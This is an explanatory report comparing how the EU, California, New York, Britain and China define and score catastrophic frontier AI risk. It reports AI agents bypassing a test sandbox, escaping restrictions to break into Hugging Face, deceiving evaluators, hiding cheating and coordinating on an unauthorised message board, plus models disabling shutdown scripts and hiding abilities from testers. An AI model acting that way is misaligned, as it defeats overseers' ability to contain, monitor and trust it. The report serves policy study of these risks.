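# Catastrophic risks from frontier AI in government assessments, and how they are weighed against benefits

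## Who assesses frontier AI risks and which risks they name

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer expert-level science questions and carry on a conversation. Since 2023, governments, parliamentary committees and expert panels have published assessments of how these models could cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. The assessors largely agree that the core dangers are help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, and AI systems that escape human control. They disagree about which other dangers to include, how likely each one is, and how much risk the benefits of AI justify.

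### Frontier AI and AI agents

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments, defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, at or beyond the level of today's most advanced systems. The definition is relative because a list of models would be out of date within months. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike a narrow one that only plays chess or ranks search results.

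Lawmakers need a precise definition of frontier AI, because a company has to know whether a law applies to it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California set its threshold at 10^26. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several continents, rejects fixed thresholds like these. It also counts the agents and robots that developers build on top of a model as frontier AI, because it holds that the frontier depends on a system's tools, permissions and surroundings as well as its model.

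An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, with little human involvement. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent makes a plan, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and decides what to do next. It may repeat this hundreds of times before a person looks at the outcome. Bengio and colleagues see a heightened risk here because people have less opportunity to step in before a mistake does harm. They report that coding agents can reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Their evidence stops at December 2025, and that figure is already out of date.

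### What a risk assessment does

Governments assess AI risks in much the same way as they have long assessed risks such as floods and pandemics. Officials name a hazard, meaning an event or activity that could cause harm, and describe a scenario in which it does, with an actor, a system and a target. They then judge how likely the scenario is and how bad it would be, and advise ministers on what to do.

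The method is hard to apply to biological weapons. The hazard is a model that gives expert-level laboratory instructions, and the scenario is that a malicious novice follows them and produces a pathogen. The impact could be enormous. The likelihood depends on how far material barriers, such as the difficulty of getting equipment and ingredients, still stop people who have good instructions, and Bengio and colleagues judge this difficult to assess. Even so, several developers added extra safeguards to new models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

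Officials can use records of past floods to assess flood risk, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in useless or harmful rules, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Much of the argument over these assessments is about which of those mistakes a government would rather risk.

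### From Bletchley Park to an international report

Official assessment of frontier AI as a separate subject dates largely from November 2023, when the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration there agreeing that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and pointing to misuse, control and cybersecurity. The declaration also recognised wider concerns, including human rights, fairness and privacy. This division between frontier dangers and broader social ones has shaped most official lists since.

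Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests frontier models and advises ministers, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release. Its work also covers models from outside Britain and the United States. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed one of AISI's sandboxes, sealed environments meant to contain a model during a test, in August 2026.

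The summit also mandated the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel. *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as the country's member. The published list of nominating countries includes China, India and the United Kingdom but not the United States, although many of the writers and advisers work at American universities.

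A minister can cite the findings as independent science but cannot claim that other governments have accepted them, despite the list of countries involved. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the text. AISI supplies part of the secretariat and the Crown owns the copyright, but the disclaimer states that the contents do not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. No government approved the text line by line, as governments do with the summaries of the UN's climate panel. The writers also make no policy recommendations.

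A second international body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The brief covered a July incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity exercise got round their restrictions and broke into another company's systems. The Chinese local broadcaster 青州广电, in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), reported that the agents had also deceived evaluators and tried to hide their cheating. Months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities for a true loss of control. The break-in makes their evidence look dated but does not by itself refute them, since their definition requires that nobody has a clear path to regaining control.

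### Four kinds of document

Official documents on AI risk carry different weight, though readers often quote them as if they were equal. These differences explain a good deal about what each document contains.

A scientific review gathers evidence but imposes no obligations, so it can include risks that its authors consider poorly understood.

A risk register lists risks in order of priority, with an owner and a plan for each, so each entry gives a named part of government work to do. In Britain, the Cabinet Office published a Chronic Risks Analysis in 2025, which covers lasting challenges rather than sudden emergencies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate register for AI.

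Parliamentary committees take evidence from witnesses and publish reports with recommendations. Ministers are expected to reply but don't have to agree. A House of Commons committee published such a report on AI in November 2026.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. In the EU, the AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice that accompanies it is "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that don't sign the code must comply with the Act another way. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to keeping the systemic risks from their models "acceptable", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Drafters have reason to keep legal lists of risks short because each item costs somebody money.

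China's main document falls between these kinds. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, produced the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that companies do not have to follow the framework, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. Chinese developers therefore have good reason to take it into account.

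### The lists side by side

| Document | Kind and force | Risks named |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues | Scientific review; no recommendations | Malicious use: AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions: unreliability, loss of control. Systemic risks: labour markets, human autonomy |
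| EU Code of Practice (2025), safety and security chapter | Voluntary means of complying with a binding law | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding state law | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyber attack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades its developer's or user's control |
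| UK Chronic Risks Analysis (2025) | Government risk register | AI as a lasting challenge for the country |
| UK technology department's AI risk register | Departmental risk register | AI risks across the economy |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026), by TC260 | Voluntary guidance that regulators may use as a benchmark | Inherent: unreliable or disobedient models, bias, personal data, supply chains. Application: agents, robots, cyber attacks. Derivative: effects on society, the environment and ethics, escape from human control |

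Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control recur across the detailed lists, regardless of the politics of the bodies that wrote them. The lists differ slightly in which weapons they cover. Bengio and colleagues include only biological and chemical weapons, while the European and Californian drafters add radiological and nuclear ones. The Chinese committee warned in its 2024 version that AI could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

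The EU's four categories are narrower than their labels suggest. CBRN covers models that make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident much easier or much worse. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence is meant to cover large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, so ordinary online fraud falls outside it. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. METR, an American group that evaluates frontier models, had already put the same four categories at the head of a sample safety policy based mainly on the Code's third draft. It presented them as potential catastrophic risks, a phrase closer to Californian usage than to the EU's.

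Manipulation is the most contested item on the European list. The Californian law has no equivalent category. Bengio and colleagues include manipulation, but the evidence they cite is modest. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but documented real-world use is not yet widespread.

The International AI Safety Report covered privacy in its 2025 edition but dropped it in 2026, along with bias, copyright and environmental impacts. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, so the omission does not mean that privacy risks were found to have shrunk. TC260 includes personal data among the risks that arise from flaws in the technology itself. In Europe, there was a separate dispute over the place of fundamental rights in the Code.

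Several documents discuss bias and effects on jobs, but officials seldom call either catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues cover labour markets at length and report that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, with some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The World Internet Conference authors sort risks into five areas and put employment and education under "social cognition and structural risks", separate from "catastrophic and existential risks". They consider crime, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing concerns, where harm is already visible. They think the catastrophic area could have the widest consequences but that its triggers remain poorly understood. They do not speak for the Chinese government or any other, and they leave out military uses.

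Academic lists show how much the selection of risks is a matter of choice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six commonly discussed catastrophic risks: CBRN, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. The EU's list of four leaves out environmental and geopolitical risk but includes manipulation, which the paper's six do not.

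### How China sorts the risks

The Chinese framework classifies risks by where they originate. Inherent risks come from defects in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use, misuse or abuse the technology. Derivative risks are the effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

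TC260 divides what Western lists call loss of control among three categories. Under inherent risks, it describes a case like the July 2026 break-in, in which models exploited weaknesses in a test environment to raise their scores and then entered real outside systems. It classes this as behaviour that departs from expectations, along with reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or hid their abilities from testers. It lists autonomous cyber attacks by agents under application risks, and escape from human control under derivative risks. A European developer would probably classify the whole episode as cyber offence and loss of control. In California, the attack would match the kind of conduct that SB 53 describes, but it would count as catastrophic only if the casualties or damage exceeded the law's threshold.

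The 2024 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework already stated that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. The 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence as the possible starting point, along with a principle of preventing loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that this version paired specific risks with technical countermeasures and recommended a national system for AI safety assessment. Carnegie cautioned, however, that the science of measuring such risks was immature everywhere. Version 3.0 goes further on agents, and its preface warns of models that have begun to improve themselves. It also calls for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risks" from AI.

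TC260 lists as a supply-chain risk that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. None of the Western documents in the table has an equivalent entry. The complaint is plainly aimed at the United States, and it shows that a government's list of hazards partly reflects what it fears from other governments.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

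Two of the most cited documents in this literature use "systemic risk" to mean different things, which causes confusion.

The EU's AI Act makes systemic risk a legal category. It covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's examples include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model, according to a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

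Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for harms that result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. These harms can occur without any single model failing or anyone intending harm. When millions of people and firms adopt AI, each for sensible reasons, their combined choices can reduce demand for junior staff or weaken people's habit of thinking for themselves. They note in a footnote that EU law uses the term differently.

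So a model that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent poses a systemic risk under EU rules but a malicious-use risk in the International AI Safety Report. The Report counts mass unemployment caused by AI as a systemic risk, but it is not one of the four risks that the Code specifies. The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, whereas any one developer could do little about a slow change in the labour market, for which the remedies lie mostly with governments.

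## When a risk counts as catastrophic

Governments that agree on the main dangers still disagree about how much harm counts as catastrophic. California law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. EU law describes the harm without giving a number. British officials score national emergencies from 1 to 5 and reserve "catastrophic" for a 5, which for deaths begins above 1,000, twenty times California's figure of 50.

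### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activity will contribute materially to harm above the threshold, in a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three listed things.

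All of those conditions apply together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank's guide to the law, lists the harm threshold and the three kinds of conduct as if any one were enough. Under the statute, a model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could also foreseeably contribute to harm on the required scale.

The Act's only test of probability is that a risk be "foreseeable and material." It defines neither word and gives no percentage, so lawyers could argue about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a very deadly attack qualifies. The definition clearly covers risks as well as harms, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before it has injured anyone. Large developers set their own thresholds for deciding when a model poses such a risk.

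The risk may come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. This covers models that a company uses only internally, as well as stored models that a thief might copy. The definition applies only to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or have begun to. A risk from a smaller company's model would therefore fall outside it, even if the model helped to kill thousands of people. Legislators acknowledged in the Act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

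The model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. A terrorist who releases a nerve agent is the main cause of the deaths, but a model that supplied the missing production steps may still have contributed materially. A test of sole or direct causation would excuse the developer whenever a human made the final decision.

The casualty threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if no one dies. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, but a later California State Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50, the figure that became law. The legislature gave no reason in its findings for setting the thresholds at 50 people and $1 billion. Property may be tangible or intangible, so the $1 billion in damage or loss can include money, software and trade secrets as well as buildings.

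The harm must arise from "a single incident", a phrase that the Act leaves undefined. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyber attack or would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
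- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model's help with a weapons plot counts as a catastrophic risk even if people are fully in charge of the plot. Cyber attacks and ordinary crimes count only if the model carries them out with almost no human involvement.

Legislators then added three exclusions. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a rough test of uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. A developer can cite a textbook in its defense, but not a rival's chatbot. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little to the main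 definition, but it reassures developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature set a different threshold in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. The bill defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum considered its liability standard narrower than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Many catastrophes are foreseeable without being probable, so California could have required a developer to assess a risk that New York's wording left out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended version largely follows California's approach to catastrophic risk.

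The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold for models but not for harm. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Act's definition of systemic risk relies on this term, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the category changes as those models improve. The harmful effects may be actual or reasonably foreseeable, and some, such as damage to fundamental rights, can't sensibly be measured in deaths or euros.

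This definition is much broader and vaguer than California's. A developer cannot tell from it whether a risk of 30 deaths would qualify, and has to rely on the Code of Practice and regulators' guidance.

### How Britain scores a national risk

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. Emergency planners use it to decide what to prepare for, so they need a ranking of risks more than a legal boundary, and nobody is required to comply with it. The register covers 95 risks, including 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

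The department responsible for a risk first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials then estimate the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. For an attack, analysts weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the targets.

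A resulting percentage below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and anything above 25% scores 5. Each band covers chances roughly five times as high as the one below. The labels can mislead because British intelligence analysts call a 5–25% chance "highly unlikely", while the guide labels a score of 4 "High". The top band starts as low as 25% because every event in the register is fairly unlikely.

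Impact has its own scale. Officials rate the scenario on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. They then combine the ratings into one score. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, sets out example bands for three of the measures:

| Score | Label | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
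|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.) The scale is logarithmic, with each step up multiplying deaths by about five and cost by about ten.

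### The scenarios added in July 2026

The 2026 edition has several new digital risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reported the scores for three cyber attack scenarios. In one, attackers disrupt one or more shared data centres and steal customer information and intellectual property. In another, they plant destructive malware in a water company's control systems, and the company can no longer monitor or control its equipment. In the third, an attack on policing systems compromises investigations and cuts officers off from intelligence.

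All three have a likelihood of 5–25% and an impact of "moderate". The magazine explains "moderate" as up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Those are the upper limits of level 3 in the 2025 table, so the scale appears unchanged.

The new digital-outage scenario ranks higher. Officials based it on the global IT failure of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. On the guide's matrix, this "digital resilience failure" has an impact of 4, "significant", and a likelihood of 5–25%. Infosecurity Magazine instead gave ranges of 1% to over 25% for likelihood and moderate to catastrophic for impact. Both can be right, because the register plots a central score for each risk, with lines around it to show the uncertainty.

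The accidental outage ranks above the deliberate attack because it could stop communications, transport, border control and financial systems all at once, while the attack hits one or more data centres. Similarly, the guide raised the failure of water infrastructure to "catastrophic" after further analysis of the effects on essential services, but kept the cyber attack on a water company at "moderate".

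Cyber attacks can also cause events that the register scores separately. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that an earlier edition rated a failure of the national electricity network as catastrophic, and that a cyber attack could cause such a failure. The cyber entries alone therefore understate what officials think a cyber attack could do.

### Just over California's line

Suppose an AI agent acting without supervision attacks a British hospital system and 51 people die. The harm exceeds California's threshold, but on the British table 51 deaths score 3, "moderate". The death toll alone would score 5 only if more than 1,000 people died. If the attack seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody, the casualty count would score only 2, "limited".

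A loss of just over $1 billion gives a similar result, because it is less than £1 billion and falls in the band for hundreds of millions. The final British score could still be higher, because officials also consider disruption to essential services, public outrage and damage to security. A cyber attack that killed 51 people by shutting down hospitals across the country would probably score above 3.

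Even within Britain, organisations rate severity differently. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit company, ranks cyber attacks by financial impact on its own scale of 1 to 5. Computer Weekly reported that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had prepared attacks that could cause more than £5 billion of damage. The centre's Ciaran Martin called this a Category 5, but a cost of £5 billion scores only 4 in the national register.

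California's threshold serves a different purpose from the British scale, so none of this makes it too low. Legislators set the threshold to decide which risks a company must assess and disclose, while British officials use their scale to compare all kinds of national emergencies, including floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents. A government can reasonably rate 60 deaths as moderate compared with a pandemic and still expect a software developer to prevent them.

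### Acute and chronic risks

An acute risk is a discrete, time-limited event, such as a flood or terrorist attack, that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, national security or people's way of life. Climate change is the usual example, and the British government has also classed AI as a chronic risk since 2023.

Part of the reason is how officials assess risk. They can estimate the chance of a flood of a given size in the next five years, but they can say little that is useful about the chance that AI will "happen". According to the 2025 register, chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective. Officials study these risks through what they call futures and systems thinking, and publish the results separately in the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*.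 The register lists "impacts from use and capability" of AI among the drivers of chronic risk, alongside disinformation, fraud and antimicrobial resistance.

The 2025 register says that advances in AI have implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", but its two examples, misinformation and lost competitiveness, both develop slowly. The same passage appears almost word for word in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), so it hardly changed during two years of rapid progress in AI.

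Chronic risks can still be severe. The same 2023 document estimated that Britain has 7,600 deaths a year from antimicrobial resistance, more than seven times the level at which a single event counts as catastrophic. It also estimated that serious and organised crime costs at least £37 billion a year, well inside the top band for economic damage. The matrix omits both because they are not events.

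In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which AI escapes human control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the existing register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not commit to including them in the next register.

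The July edition of the guide still gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk, and its new risks do not include a loss of control. But the edition changed how AI features in the entries for acute risks. Departments must now show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI appear in acute events and make them worse. According to the guide, AI can automate the launch of a cyber attack and lower the barrier to entry. Officials also added interference in democratic processes as an acute risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this includes the "deterioration of the online information space", which looks chronic by the government's own definition.

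By October 2026 ministers were preparing specifically for an AI emergency. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to serious incidents involving AI agents, and warned that such an incident "could play out quicker and wider" than those governments are designed to handle. An incident that unfolds faster than an ordinary emergency is a very acute risk, so the chronic label is hard to defend for a runaway agent, though it still fits AI's effects on jobs or public trust.

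In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that officials should assess both the likelihood of acute risks and the country's vulnerability to them, including how fast each risk develops and whether response plans would work. This approach would suit AI incidents, since nobody has a good way to estimate how likely they are.

The method is also hard to apply to AI agents. Officials estimate malicious risks over two years, using attackers' intent and capability, and accidents over five years, using data and modelling. If an agent breaks into a company's systems to help it finish a task, no human intended an attack, but the event is hardly a mechanical failure either. The department in charge would have to choose between the two approaches, and its choice could change the score.

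### Four hard cases

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang that lacks the skill to break into a hospital network directs a frontier model through each step of the attack, and 200 patients die. Under SB 53 this is probably not a catastrophic risk, however much the model contributed, because people supervised the cyber attack, it involved no CBRN weapon, and the model obeyed its user. Yet the legislature's own findings include "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks that concern it. The classification would matter to the developer, and much would depend on whether the human supervision was "meaningful", the term SB 53 uses. If the gang only chose the target and came back a day later, its supervision might not qualify. In the EU, the Code of Practice covers large, sophisticated cyber attacks whether or not a person is directing the model. British officials would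 score the consequences regardless of the tool, and 200 deaths fall at the very top of their "moderate" band.

Suppose an unsupervised agent steals ten million people's records without physically harming anyone. California's list of crimes includes theft, and its definition of property includes intangible property, so the case could qualify if the loss exceeded $1 billion, or $100 a record. But copying a record may not count as "damage to, or loss of, property", because the owner still has it. The costs of informing customers and the distress of the people affected may not count either. The EU's definition fits this harm better because it mentions fundamental rights, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as one. The theft would still need to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Britain's data-centre scenario already includes stolen customer data, and the public's reaction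 would add to the score.

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems but caused losses far below $1 billion. The event was not a catastrophe under any of the definitions, but it may be evidence that one is foreseeable. SB 53 partly allows for this through a separate category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 15 days. A loss of control that injures one person qualifies. Even if nobody is hurt, an incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens inside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer could argue that a cybersecurity exercise falls under this exception, and a regulator could answer that the exercise was meant to elicit hacking, not deception. The British register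 has no category for near misses, but the Cabinet Office has said that the government will look at how to identify and report them.

Finally, suppose that AI systems run 10,000 separate frauds, each of which costs its victim $200,000. The total is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but no single incident comes close. A prosecutor might try to treat the frauds as one incident if a single operation ran them all, but that argument would fail if hundreds of unconnected criminals did. British officials would class the losses as fraud, a chronic risk, and would not score them on the matrix. Only the EU's definition is built around harm that spreads at scale, although the Code's cyber category leaves out ordinary online fraud. All three systems are weakest on slow and scattered harm, which may make up much of the damage from AI.

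### Should there be a number at all?

A numerical threshold makes the law easier to follow and enforce. Companies that face penalties need to know in advance which risks they must assess, and courts need a standard to hold them to. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it is easier to prove a statement false when the definition includes a number. The threshold also keeps the law narrow. Without one, campaigners would have reason to call every serious harm catastrophic, and companies to call none catastrophic. Neither side can easily change a threshold after a disaster if the legislature set it beforehand.

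Critics can reply that the thresholds are falsely precise, since nobody can forecast whether an attack would kill 40 people or 60. This objection is more serious for cyber attacks and theft, where losses vary widely and depend on luck, than for biological weapons, which could foreseeably kill so many more than 50 people that the exact threshold makes no difference. Developers also make the estimates themselves, and a developer that expects to have to explain a $1 billion estimate to the state has some incentive to estimate $900 million instead.

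SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, so the threshold will fall in real terms each year until the legislature changes it. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

Britain's bands are less abrupt than a single threshold, because one more death raises a risk's score by one at most and officials can show their uncertainty around the score. They have this flexibility because a score imposes no duty on anyone. Lawmakers who want to impose duties can use several thresholds, as California did when it set a much lower one for reporting incidents than for catastrophic risk. Existing British rules on digital failures set even lower thresholds. In the English health service,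 a single excess death, or more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm, can trigger a report.

The argument over the casualty figure may be focused on the wrong part of California's definition. Raising the figure from 50 back to 100, or cutting it to 10, would not change the outcome in any of the four hard cases. Those outcomes depend on what counts as "meaningful" oversight, "property" and "a single incident", and the legislature defined only one of the three.

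## Loss of human control

Loss of control is the only one of the three dangers recurring across the official lists that does not require a human attacker. In 2023, UK government analysts wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to Westminster Brief. Some experts call loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to matter, according to ASIS's summary of the International AI Safety Report.

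### What officials mean by the term

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition's definition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps.

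The newer wording covers a case that the older one arguably misses. A government might know how to stop a runaway system, by shutting down the data centres it runs on, but hesitate because hospitals and banks depend on the same machines. The government would then have a clear path to regaining control, but an extremely costly one.

The emergency-response paper favours this definition because it reserves the most urgent planning for catastrophic cases, but it does so only roughly. Malware can be very expensive to remove from the world's computers even if it kills no one, and an AI agent that copied itself widely could be similar. A permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction, as the paper notes, though people would have to live with whatever followed.

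Other definitions set a much lower bar. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting incidents from public sources, quotes one from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Under that definition, an operator has lost control once a system strays so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent unintended outcomes or return it to a safe state. That could describe a brief incident at one company. In the loosest usage, even a chatbot that slips past a guardrail counts. IST handles this range with warning levels from 0 to 5, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A graded scale at least lets officials record a small escape without calling it a catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the more basic objection that much of this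 literature never defines control, which leaves it unclear what people would be losing.

The British government has avoided defining AI loss of control. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the technology department defines the term and whether other departments share its definition. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, replied on 5 March without giving a definition. He said that many experts take the possibility seriously, that AISI was studying the relevant capabilities and tendencies, and that a funding consortium called the Alignment Project would distribute up to £27 million for research. Yet the Cabinet Office had told Parliament that the technology department's risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. Officials were therefore assessing scenarios they had not defined in public, so outsiders could not tell which incidents would count as loss of control.

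### Malfunction, misuse and loss of control

Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a type of malfunction, alongside failures of reliability. Their examples of unreliability, as listed by the legal blog Inside Privacy, are fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice. When a chatbot invents a drug dose, it is doing its task badly, and the harm can stop once somebody notices. Loss of control differs because the system may be very good at its task, and noticing the problem would not be enough to end it.

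Loss of control, unlike misuse, does not require a person who wants the harm. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, drew this distinction when he wrote in a 2025 letter to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people using them.

Most cases fall into three categories, depending on whether anybody wanted the outcome and whether people could stop it without unacceptable consequences. If somebody wanted it, the case is misuse. If nobody wanted it and the operator can simply switch the system off, it is an ordinary malfunction, even if it has already done serious damage. If nobody wanted it and switching the system off is ruinous or impossible, people have lost control.

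Some cases combine misuse with loss of control. The Singapore Consensus points out that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, creating a situation that no human can reverse. The November 2026 cyber attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions looks like misuse alone. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI tools had probably enabled it, and in the same session warned about AI escaping human control. Unless investigators find that an agent acted on its own, the attack is not evidence that AI systems escape their operators.

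People can also lose control without any system acting against them. In a "passive" loss of control, they hand over one decision after another, because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same, until they can no longer practically take the decisions back. In an "active" loss of control, systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) narrows the subject further to systems that seek power when no human intended it, excluding those that are merely unpredictable. Most of the public debate is about active loss of control, and the events of summer 2026 were also of this kind.

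### The agent incidents of 2026

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

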